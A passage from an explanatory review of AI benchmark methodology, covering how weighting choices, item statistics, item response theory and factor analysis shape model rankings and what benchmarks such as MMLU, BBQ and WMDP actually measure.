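GPT-4's lead of more than four points on understanding over reproduction disappears, so the shortage of simple factual questions is no longer needed to explain it. GPT-4 now scores slightly higher on reproduction if every item counts equally, but slightly higher on understanding if every area does. Classroom management partly explains the switch, because it supplies 13 per cent of the reproduction items and GPT-4 did well on them. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 scores lowest on application either way, which supports the paper's conclusion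 that it was worst at applying knowledge, but the gap between application and understanding is only about two standard errors.

The mix of levels hardly affects the overall score, because accuracy is similar at all three. Weighting them equally would produce 39.4 per cent. Accuracy varies far more by area, from 27.4 per cent for designing educational programmes to 61.0 per cent for classroom management. Giving classroom management half the weight, while the other areas kept their relative shares, would raise the total to about 49 per cent, and doing the same for programme design would lower it to about 34 per cent. A school that mainly wants help with classroom management and one that mainly wants help planning courses should therefore expect quite different results from the same model.

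The uneven mix of levels within areas also affects comparisons between areas. GPT-4 scored 50.0 per cent on teaching computer science and 47.3 per cent on tutoring. But two thirds of the computer science items test application, and GPT-4 did much better on those than on the computer science items that test understanding. If both areas had the same mix of levels as the whole benchmark, GPT-4 would score 43.8 per cent on computer science and 48.7 per cent on tutoring. This corrected comparison is still rough, because only 26 computer science items test understanding.

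These results cover only one model, so they can't be used to calculate effective weights, which depend on differences between models. Testing the second meaning of proportionality requires a benchmark that many models have completed.

### Averaging by item or by subject

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After cleaning the data and leaving out the "miscellaneous" subject, they had 13,232 items in 56 subjects. The number of items per subject ranged from 91 in college physics to 1,534 in professional law, with a median of 173. The second largest subject, moral scenarios, had 895.

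If every item counts equally, law has 11.6 per cent of the weight, about 17 times as much as college physics, which has 0.7 per cent. If every subject counts equally, each has 1.8 per cent, and one physics item counts as much as about 17 law items. It is hard to think of a definition of general knowledge that would justify the weights that come from counting items equally. They probably reflect how much practice material was available for each subject.

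Whether scores are averaged by item or by subject can change which model ranks higher. A model that scores 50 per cent on law and moral scenarios and 70 per cent on everything else would total 66.3 per cent by item and 69.3 per cent by subject, because those two subjects hold 18 per cent of the items but are only two of the 56 subjects. A second model that scores 68 per cent on every subject would rank above it by item and below it by subject.

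Most real models are less uneven than that. Xie and colleagues found that scores on different subjects were strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.916. When correlations are this high, both averages will usually rank models in nearly the same order. But about 98 per cent of the models were community-made variants, mostly built on a few underlying models, and they ranged from very small to very large. This range partly explains the high correlations, because a much larger model tends to be better at everything. Correlations may be lower among a handful of leading models of similar quality, whose order people argue about.

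A score averaged by subject also depends on how the benchmark's creators divided the subjects. MMLU treats high school mathematics and abstract algebra as separate subjects, so mathematics gets more weight than it would as one subject. The 16 areas of the teaching benchmark had the same problem.

Xie and colleagues propose a more sophisticated overall score. They estimate each model's ability in each subject, on a scale with the same average and spread for every subject. They then find the set of overall abilities closest, on average, to the 56 sets of subject abilities. A subject no longer gains weight from having more items, as law does, or more widely spread scores. Subjects still count equally, however, so splitting mathematics into two subjects would still count it twice.

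### Weights that developers choose

Developers who combine several benchmarks into one index have to choose weights openly, because adding up all the items would make little sense. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare the latest models, is a good example. The firm launched version 5 in October 2026 with nine tests in four categories, each worth 25 per cent. The item counts in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

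| Test | Category | Items | Share of all items | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 1.8% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 12.7% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 1.9% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 2.6% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 1.3% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 1.4% | 15% |
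| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 40 | 0.8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 58.2% | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 19.4% | 10% |

If every item counted equally, two tests of short questions would make up more than three quarters of the index, and the long coding and office tasks would hardly matter. The chosen weights avoid this, but they make a few items very influential. Each of the 40 physics problems in CritPt counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. A model that solves one more CritPt problem on every attempt gains 0.25 points on the index. Four more problems would therefore add one point, which was the gap between first and second place at the launch, when Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57.

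Claude Opus 5.5 is four points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and four points behind it on Terminal-Bench-Science. By the rule above, Artificial Analysis would have to move about 12.5 percentage points of weight from the first test to the second to erase Claude's one-point lead in the total score. That is most of FrontierCode's weight, so the order is fairly stable under this change. But the scores are rounded, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

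Changing the tests in an index can affect the total score much more than changing their weights. In the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12 points behind, though its weights were not yet public at the launch. About 7 of the 12 points come from two new tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 and 25 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index, it scores highest of any model. Much of the change in the gap therefore came from the tests, though somebody who followed only the totals might conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind.

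The scale of each test's scores also affects its effective weight. AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, has a published weight of 15 per cent. It produces an Elo rating, a number based on head-to-head comparisons, which Artificial Analysis converts to the same scale as the other tests by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise that to 1.5 points without changing the published weight.

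*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives ten broad abilities equal weight, so each makes up 10 per cent of an "AGI score". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities, which include mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, are derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both totals match the sums of the published parts.

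No weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. But the score is also supposed to show how far a model is from AGI, and that distance depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. It would score 76 per cent if mathematics had half the weight and the other abilities shared the rest equally, but 32 per cent if memory storage had half the weight instead.

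Equal weights also depend on how one counts the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. If the two were combined into one ability out of nine, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent. The weight of each part likewise depends on how many parts its ability has. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 per cent each and speed has ten worth 1 per cent each, so history counts twice as much as simple reaction time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, separates the theory of human intelligence, which is independent of AI, from the later choice of weights, which is discretionary and needs disclosure. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose that they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and say that other schemes could be reasonable.

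### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Any weighted average allows a model to make up for a weakness with a strength somewhere else. With ten equal weights, ten extra points in mathematics cancel out ten lost points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general while failing completely at something essential. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means,

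$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ penalise uneven scores more heavily, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58 per cent (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

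The objection is sound, but the new figures are less reliable than they look. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16 per cent depends on the size of that number. If every zero were replaced with 1 per cent, which is hardly a meaningful difference in memory, the geometric mean would be about 39 per cent.

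Fourati also argues that the stricter scores agree better with difficult reasoning tests, such as one on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match, because test designers can make scores as low as they like by choosing harder items.

A simpler way to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses is to set a minimum requirement. Artificial Analysis does this within some of its tests. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a rule scores zero on that task, however much of the work it completed. The firm still averages across tasks and tests, so a model with several such failures can have a respectable total.

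### How much rankings change in practice

Some developers have recalculated their rankings under other weights. The results range from almost no change to a new winner.

*FinTrace* (2026) tests how models use software tools in financial tasks and ranks 13 models on nine metrics. The paper also reports rankings with each metric removed in turn, with two groups of metrics weighted equally, and with the median in place of the average. The lowest Kendall's tau between any of these rankings and the original was 0.974. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if every pair is in the same order. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so 0.974 means that a single pair changed places.

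*HandWorldBench* (2026) evaluates AI systems that predict how scenes involving hands will develop. Its score gives equal weight to six categories. The paper also reports rankings under 88,913 other sets of weights. These cover every combination on a fine grid that varies each category's weight from half to one and a half times its original value. The same system always came first, and no system moved more than three places, but the order in the middle of the ranking depended on the weights.

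*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far models change their register when a prompt asks them to. The same four models led under every combined score the developers tried, but the order of the first three was not stable, and the developers call it an artefact of the weights. Readers can therefore rely on the leaderboard to identify the leading group, but not the best model within it.

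The largest change occurred in *What Comes Next?*, which ranks 32 combinations of AI systems. When the paper left out the AI judges' scores and used only automatic metrics, one system rose from 15th place to first. Yet the rank correlation with the original leaderboard never fell below 0.905 under any of the 18 alternative scoring rules. If one system jumps from 15th to first and the other 31 keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.96. A high correlation therefore shows that most systems kept roughly the same rank, but it doesn't show whether the top system changed, which matters to anyone choosing the best one.

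These benchmarks are a small and probably favourable sample, since developers who test the stability of their rankings may be more careful than most. The checks also varied only the weights of existing components, so they cannot show what would happen if a benchmark included an aspect that it leaves out. The change in the gap between open-weight models and the leader suggests that adding such an aspect can matter more than reweighting.

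### Choosing weights or reporting a profile

Equal weights are simple, and a developer who commits to them can't adjust them later to favour a particular model. Choosing them is still a judgement that all the aspects matter equally, and it makes the score depend on how the construct is divided into aspects. Equal weights make most sense when the definition treats the aspects as equally necessary and nobody knows enough to rank them.

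Importance weights depend on how much success or failure in each aspect matters, and people with different aims will disagree about that. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce a commercial newsletter's benchmark, which covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They think it is a mistake to base a benchmark on each sector's share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their selection suits someone who wants to follow that revenue, if their forecast is right, but an insurance company would learn little from it.

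Usage weights follow how often people do each kind of task. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own mix of tests. The legal index should help a law firm more than a general index would, if its tests resemble the firm's work. But usage weights are small for rare tasks, even those where a mistake would be disastrous, like the medical emergencies mentioned earlier. If developers base the weights on records of how people use AI now, the weights will also be small for tasks that people don't hand to models because the models are still bad at them.

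A *profile* reports the score on each aspect separately and leaves the weighting to the reader. In the profiles Raschka publishes for the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 comes from 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning. A model with 26 in all four categories would have the same total but would be worse at knowledge work and better at science. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a profile for a similar reason. A system could have an AGI score of 90 per cent and still be unable to store new memories, which would severely limit what it could do.

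Each score in a profile is less certain than the total score because it is based on fewer items. For a model that gets 60 per cent right, the margin of error is about 2.5 points on MMLU's 1,534 law items but 10 points on its 91 college physics items. Many of the highs and lows in a profile of 56 subjects would therefore be due to chance. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by using a model's results in other subjects to improve the estimate for each one. They assume that a model's abilities in different subjects are similar, which is usually reasonable but could hide a real weakness in a subject with few items.

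A reader who has to choose one model will need to combine the scores somehow, and may do it less carefully than the developer would. For most benchmarks it therefore makes sense to publish the profile along with a total, its weights and the reason for them. If one model leads on every aspect, the weights don't affect the choice. Otherwise, the developer can report the weights at which the order changes. For the two models in the first example, A is the better choice if the first aspect makes up more than 60 per cent of the work.

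## What model responses reveal about the items

The response matrix is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A model's total score is the sum of its row, while a column shows which models got that item right. A developer can compare the columns to find items that are too easy to separate the models, have a wrong answer key, or depend on something nobody meant to test.

### Difficulty and discrimination

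Test developers start with two statistics for each item. *Item difficulty* is the share of models that answer correctly, so a higher figure, confusingly, means an easier item. *Item discrimination* measures how well success on an item separates models that do well on the rest of the benchmark from models that do badly. It is the correlation between the scores on item $j$ and the models' totals on all the other items:

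$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}\Big(Y_{ij},\ \sum_{k \neq j} Y_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum leaves out item $j$ because it would otherwise correlate with itself. In this invented example, five models answer five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
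| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Discrimination | none | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.51 | |

Every model gets item 1 right, so it doesn't discriminate between models or affect their ranking. Only one model solves each of items 4 and 5, so they are equally difficult. The strongest model solves item 4, but the model that solves item 5 does poorly on everything else. A developer should recheck item 5 because its answer key may be wrong. If it is, a strong model that finds the true answer gets no credit, and a weak model can get credit by guessing.

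In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated both statistics for MMLU and for MMLU-Pro, a later version with more answer options and more careful checking. For MMLU, they used answers to 567 items by 66 models from before November 2023, and for MMLU-Pro, answers to 1,000 items by 72 models from after June 2024.

Some MMLU items had discrimination near or below zero. To investigate, Jiang and colleagues sorted the models into six equal groups by their scores on the other items. On one item, with a discrimination of 0.84, success rose steadily from the weakest group to the strongest. On two others, models that scored well on the rest of the benchmark were less likely to answer correctly.

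MMLU-Pro had far fewer such items, which fits its creators' aim of removing noise. It still had some even though experts had reviewed every item, so model responses can reveal faults that reviewers miss. Many of its items were also very easy for the newer models. Jiang and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks' difficulty figures are not comparable because they come from different sets of models. The same is true of the discrimination figures, so part of the improvement could come from the choice of models.

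Slightly negative discrimination is weak evidence against an item. With 66 models, an item unrelated to the rest would have a discrimination between about −0.24 and 0.24 in 95 per cent of samples, and the range is wider if many of the models are closely related. An item may also have low discrimination without being flawed. A single geometry item in an algebra test might have low discrimination because it measures geometry, and deleting all such items would make the benchmark more uniform but reduce its coverage of the construct.

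Items can also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested four models in 12 configurations on the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The configurations differed in model, prompt and, for GPT-5.2, reasoning effort. All 12 answered the same 668 of the 828 items correctly, so any difference between their scores came from the other 160 items, whatever mix of topics those covered.

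### Item response theory

Difficulty and discrimination, calculated this way, describe an item only in relation to the models that took it. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate the test takers' abilities and the items' properties together. Xie and colleagues used its common two-parameter form for their analysis of MMLU:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j\theta_i + d_j)}}$$

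$\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The *easiness parameter* $d_j$ raises or lowers every model's chance of success on item $j$. The *discrimination parameter* $a_j$ says how quickly that chance rises with ability. This table gives the chances for three items:

| | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$, $d = 0$ | 38% | 50% | 62% |
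| $a = 2$, $d = 0$ | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| $a = 2$, $d = 2$ | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The second item separates the three models much better than the first. The third is an easier version of the second and is most useful for distinguishing between weak models.

The formula also weights items unequally. Once the item parameters are known, the estimate of a model's ability depends only on the sum of $a_j$ over the items it got right, so an item with $a = 2$ counts four times as much as one with $a = 0.5$. These weights are estimated from the models' answers, so they may not match the importance of each aspect in the construct's definition.

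Xie and colleagues require $a_j$ to be zero or more. An item that stronger models fail more often, like item 5 in the first table, would therefore get a value of about zero and hardly affect the ability estimates. That value would not show that the item's relationship with ability is negative, so the simple correlation is worth calculating as well.

School tests usually have many more test takers than items, whereas benchmarks often have more items than models. Xie and colleagues also avoid the usual assumption that abilities follow a bell curve, because models' abilities may be clustered or skewed.

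### Finding groups of items

In the two-parameter formula, each item depends on a single ability. *Factor analysis* allows more than one. It uses a few unobserved variables, called factors, to explain why the same models tend to get certain groups of items right or wrong, and it estimates each item's loading on each factor. If two items load 0.8 and 0.5 on the same factor and share nothing else, the correlation between them should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The procedure starts with many observed correlations and finds the loadings that would best reproduce them.

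The answer is not unique. If $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $\theta$ lists a model's positions on the factors, then

$$\Lambda\theta = (\Lambda R)(R^{\top}\theta)$$

for any rotation $R$, so infinitely many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Researchers usually choose the set that is easiest to read. The common *varimax* rotation looks for loadings that are either large or close to zero, so that each factor belongs to a recognisable group of items. The groups may be real, but the rule that picks out these particular factors is a convention.

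Jiang and colleagues applied factor analysis to 1,000 items meant to test basic deduction, taken from the older benchmark bAbI. One item includes the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The answer is always a sheep, a mouse, a cat or a wolf. Although every item requires the same kind of deduction, the items fell into three clear clusters that followed the answer word. Some models apparently tended to pick particular animals. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people do fear wolves, will do well on items with that answer even if it makes no deductions, and badly on the others.

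This is construct-irrelevant variance, which would be hard to detect from the total score or an expert's reading of the items. But the result depends on the models tested. A model that deduced every answer would get all 1,000 items right whichever animal it favoured, so the clusters reflect how weaker models failed.

On MMLU-Pro, Jiang and colleagues kept four factors. They sent the 100 items with the largest loadings on each factor to GPT-5, which proposed a label, and then revised the labels by hand:

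| Label | Example of an item |
|---|---|
| Formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling | Find the voltage needed to run a transformer at full load |
| Domain-specific recall and simple reasoning | Name the Federal Reserve's instruments of control |
| Conceptual understanding and explanation | Explain the term "hypothesis testing" |
| Applied synthesis and case-based judgement | Explain why a price cut might reduce demand |

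The factors cut across school subjects, so two physics items, or two psychology items, could load mainly on different factors. A blueprint with a row for each subject would therefore miss much of what separated these models.

The labels are less certain than the factors. Someone could explain hypothesis testing by recalling a textbook definition, which would fit the second label as well as the third. In the same team's analysis of the original MMLU, the sample items for two factors are both about regression functions in statistics, but the team labelled one factor as knowledge of standard frameworks and the other as recall. Jiang and colleagues think the MMLU-Pro factors support its creators' aim of demanding more reasoning than MMLU. But they gave the MMLU factors the same four labels plus a fifth, so the labels cannot show that MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning.

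To check their factors, Jiang and colleagues compared scores on each group of 100 items with scores on two outside benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). The quantitative factor correlated with both, as they had predicted, and the recall and conceptual factors did not correlate closely with either. These comparisons are better evidence of what a factor measures than its label is, though Jiang and colleagues call them descriptive.

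### When a safety benchmark measures reasoning

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, combined several factors with item response theory. The method in Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) gives each model several abilities instead of one, and each item a discrimination parameter for each ability:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik} + d_j)}}$$

Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety, but the procedure did not use this information. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. These are some of the correlations between the models' benchmark scores and their positions on the two dimensions:

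| Benchmark | Meant to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every model's position and every item's parameter on it would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ai2 treats HarmBench and StrongReject as good measures of safety, so the dimension apparently runs from safe to unsafe in these figures. The minus signs in the last column would then mean that safer models do better on HarmBench, and the size of each number matters more than its sign.

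BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and evaluators commonly group it with safety benchmarks. But its scores are almost unrelated to the safety dimension and rise with reasoning. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber. A model has to keep track of who is who and use the evidence in the text, so it can answer incorrectly without relying on a stereotype about old people.

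The correlations between BBQ scores and reasoning do not settle whether BBQ measures bias, because they fit two definitions of bias, and BBQ's developers have to choose between them. Under the first, bias means falling back on a stereotype when the text says something else. Reading the text properly is part of avoiding that, so some overlap with reasoning is part of what BBQ should measure. Under the second, bias is a preference that persists even in a model that understands the text, and the overlap is a flaw in the benchmark.

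WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and counts a lack of that knowledge as the safe result. Models that reason well tend to know more, so they get lower safety scores. A developer could improve a model's safety score on WMDP by making the model less capable overall.

The item-level results also show differences between items within the same benchmark. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails follow the safety dimension, but its copyright items, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", follow it much less closely. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer. These lean towards reasoning, which the benchmark's single score does not show.

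BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen item right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a method that used only the model's average score on the benchmark. The average was slightly better for ranking models by their predicted results on unseen items, so BenchMIRT's advantage is in explaining a score. Ai2 also used the item estimates to shorten the benchmarks to a tenth of their length, with little change to the overall results.

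All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ from one another in other ways. The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks are included, as Ai2 notes. A safety dimension and a reasoning dimension are roughly what one would expect from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks.

Studies with other mixes of benchmarks have found other dimensions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Safety tests that form one dimension when analysed alongside reasoning tests can therefore separate into several when analysed alone. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also reports three factors, from a set of general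 benchmarks. One depends mostly on two tests of common sense, and another mostly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models resist popular misconceptions. The researchers chose three factors partly because the result was easy to interpret.

### Separating capability from size

A factor may also reflect a property of the models that no item tests, such as their size. Suppose two skills are unrelated except that both improve with model size, and each correlates 0.9 with it. The skills will then correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, and factor analysis will yield one strong general ability. This problem hardly arises with people because they vary much less in scale than models, which can differ a hundredfold in parameter count.

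The main factor in such analyses largely tracks the size of the language models, and Kearns explains why in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Factor models borrowed from psychology leave out size. The scaling-law approach of Ruan and colleagues compresses the scores first and only then accounts for the scale of training. It also ignores measurement error, so its components fit the quirks of the benchmarks they came from.

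Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, has two steps. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{ik} = g_k(s_i) + u_{ik} \qquad\qquad Y_{ib} = \sum_k \lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{ik} + e_{ib}$$

where $s_i$ is the size of model $i$, $g_k$ is the expected level of capability $k$ at that size, and $u_{ik}$ is how far the model is above or below that level. The capabilities then produce the score on each test $b$, with some error $e_{ib}$. Size still matters, because larger models often are more capable, but it no longer has to appear as a capability of its own.

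Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of open models, using subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity.

Controlling for model size does not always change the number of dimensions. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from human cognitive psychology and found two dimensions. It still found two after removing the effect of size from every task, although the largest component then accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation.

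The correction requires knowing each model's size, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish. Related models also share more than size. Variants of one underlying model, like most of those in Xie and colleagues' data, may fail the same items because they inherit the same training data.

### Rating what each item demands

The methods described so far find dimensions in the answers and name them afterwards. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) instead chooses the dimensions first and rates every item on them before testing any model. Its method is called ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels".

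The scales fall into three groups, and each scale has a written rubric that describes increasing levels of demand. *Elemental* scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, attention and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and draw on research into human intelligence, animal cognition and AI. *Knowledge* scales cover what an item requires a model to know. *Extraneous* scales cover an item's length, how unusual it is and how hard its answer is to guess, which affect difficulty but aren't part of any ability. The unusualness scale matters because a model may have seen a common problem in training.

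GPT-4o applied the rubrics to items from existing benchmarks, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings. They then plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand, which gives a profile of the model's abilities on the same scales as the items. Because the items are rated before the test, a model's profile requires no other model's answers, whereas a factor score can change when researchers add other models to the analysis.

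The ratings can also show what a benchmark demands without using any scores. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often include demands their developers did not intend. They also rated 20 other benchmarks from the dispute over whether language models can reason, and suggest asking instead how much reasoning a model can do. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions if their items need different amounts of reasoning, or if one set of items is longer.

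Zhou and colleagues trained programs called assessors to predict, from an item's ratings, whether a particular model will answer it correctly. The assessors can do this even for items the model has never attempted, as long as someone has rated them. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with two factor studies of language models, one of which found three factors and the other a single general one. Neither study could predict results on a new task beyond a rough guess about which abilities the task would need. Zhou and colleagues also compared how well their scales and simpler ones predict results, including the levels of Bloom's taxonomy that Kardanova and colleagues used.

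The ratings are only as good as the rubrics, which are operational definitions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such classification reflects a culture, partly because people have to understand it. A rating also describes what an item appears to require. A rater would probably say that a bAbI item requires deduction, but the models' answers showed that the answer word mattered as well. Developers therefore need evidence from both ratings and model answers.

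### What the answers leave out

Statistics calculated from model responses cannot show whether a benchmark omits part of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a benchmark has algebra items but no geometry items. Every algebra item might have excellent discrimination, and a factor analysis might find a single strong factor, but these results would be the same whether the developer wanted to measure algebra or all of school mathematics.

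Factor analysis can also miss an aspect that many items test, because factors describe how models differ from each other. All 34,000 items in Ai2's analysis require reading, but if the models read the questions about equally well, reading will not appear as a dimension. A demand that every model meets, or that none meets, will not appear either, even if it is an essential part of the construct.

Researchers also cannot tell from the answers alone what to name a factor. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 19 personality-like traits in dozens of modified versions of each of three models. It found the same three factors in all three groups, with a match far closer than chance, but it says that each label describes only the traits with the highest loadings, "rather than a shared construct". A factor that loads on transformer voltages and other calculations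 could be quantitative reasoning, persistence through many steps, or practice on exam problems. To decide between these, a researcher needs definitions that make different predictions and new items that test where they differ.

### Whether human test structure carries over

Many benchmarks reuse tests made for people, or theories based on those tests. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, and Fang and colleagues proposed using item statistics from school pupils to place language models on the same scale as the pupils. Both approaches are safer if the items work similarly for models and people.

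For each item in the Spanish exams, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared the share of human candidates who got it right with the share of model configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40. Some mismatch was inevitable because the models got most items right, so most items tied. But in a simulation where people and models differed only in overall ability, the correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The items that were hard for the models therefore differed from those that were hard for people, at least in this one set of exams.

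Test developers normally use differential item functioning to look for bias against groups of people. The method finds items on which two groups respond differently even after allowing for their overall performance, including when one group is models and the other is people. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies it to human learners and six chatbots, using a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, and has subject experts examine the flagged items. Six chatbots is a small sample, but a developer who wants to compare models with people on a test written for people could at least remove or report the flagged items.

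The evidence on factors is strongest for personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two such questionnaires to three language models and concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar traits in models and in people. *Personality Without Persons* reports that four of the "Big Five" personality traits, which are distinct in people, merged into one in the models' answers, with correlations of at least 0.92, so four of a model's five trait scores would be nearly the same measurement. It also reports that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores.

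Even a close match between two structures can mislead. Researchers often compare loadings with Tucker's coefficient,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j x_j\,y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2\;\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

where $x_j$ is item $j$'s loading in people and $y_j$ is its loading in models. By convention, a value above 0.85 means that the structures match. Suppose three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in models. The coefficient is 0.98, although the item that matters most in people matters least in models. Whenever all the loadings are positive and similar in size, the coefficient will be high whichever item has which loading.

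*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) studied 37 models that answered workplace questionnaires in place of people. It shuffled the items and recalculated the coefficient for comparison. On a work engagement questionnaire, the match for 10 of the 37 models was no better than with shuffled items, even when it passed the usual threshold. The models' answers were also less varied than people's and more coherent, which makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

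These questionnaires have no right answers, so results from them may reveal little about tests of ability. *CogBattery* is closer to the typical benchmark, and its results are less clear. Scores on its working-memory tasks were almost uncorrelated in models (0.076) but moderately correlated in people (0.317). Unreliable scores cannot explain this difference, since the models' scores were very consistent. But the main comparison tests whether tasks that belong together correlate more strongly than other tasks, and on that measure the difference between people and models could be due to chance. In other groups of tasks, the correlations were mostly higher in models than in people.

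Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call for new tests for AI in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Jiang and colleagues reply that this undervalues existing item data, and that the main fault of current benchmarks is that they don't make constructs explicit. A developer who borrows ten abilities from human psychology should not assume that models also have ten, and can check this using the models' answers.

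## What a smaller set of items can and cannot do

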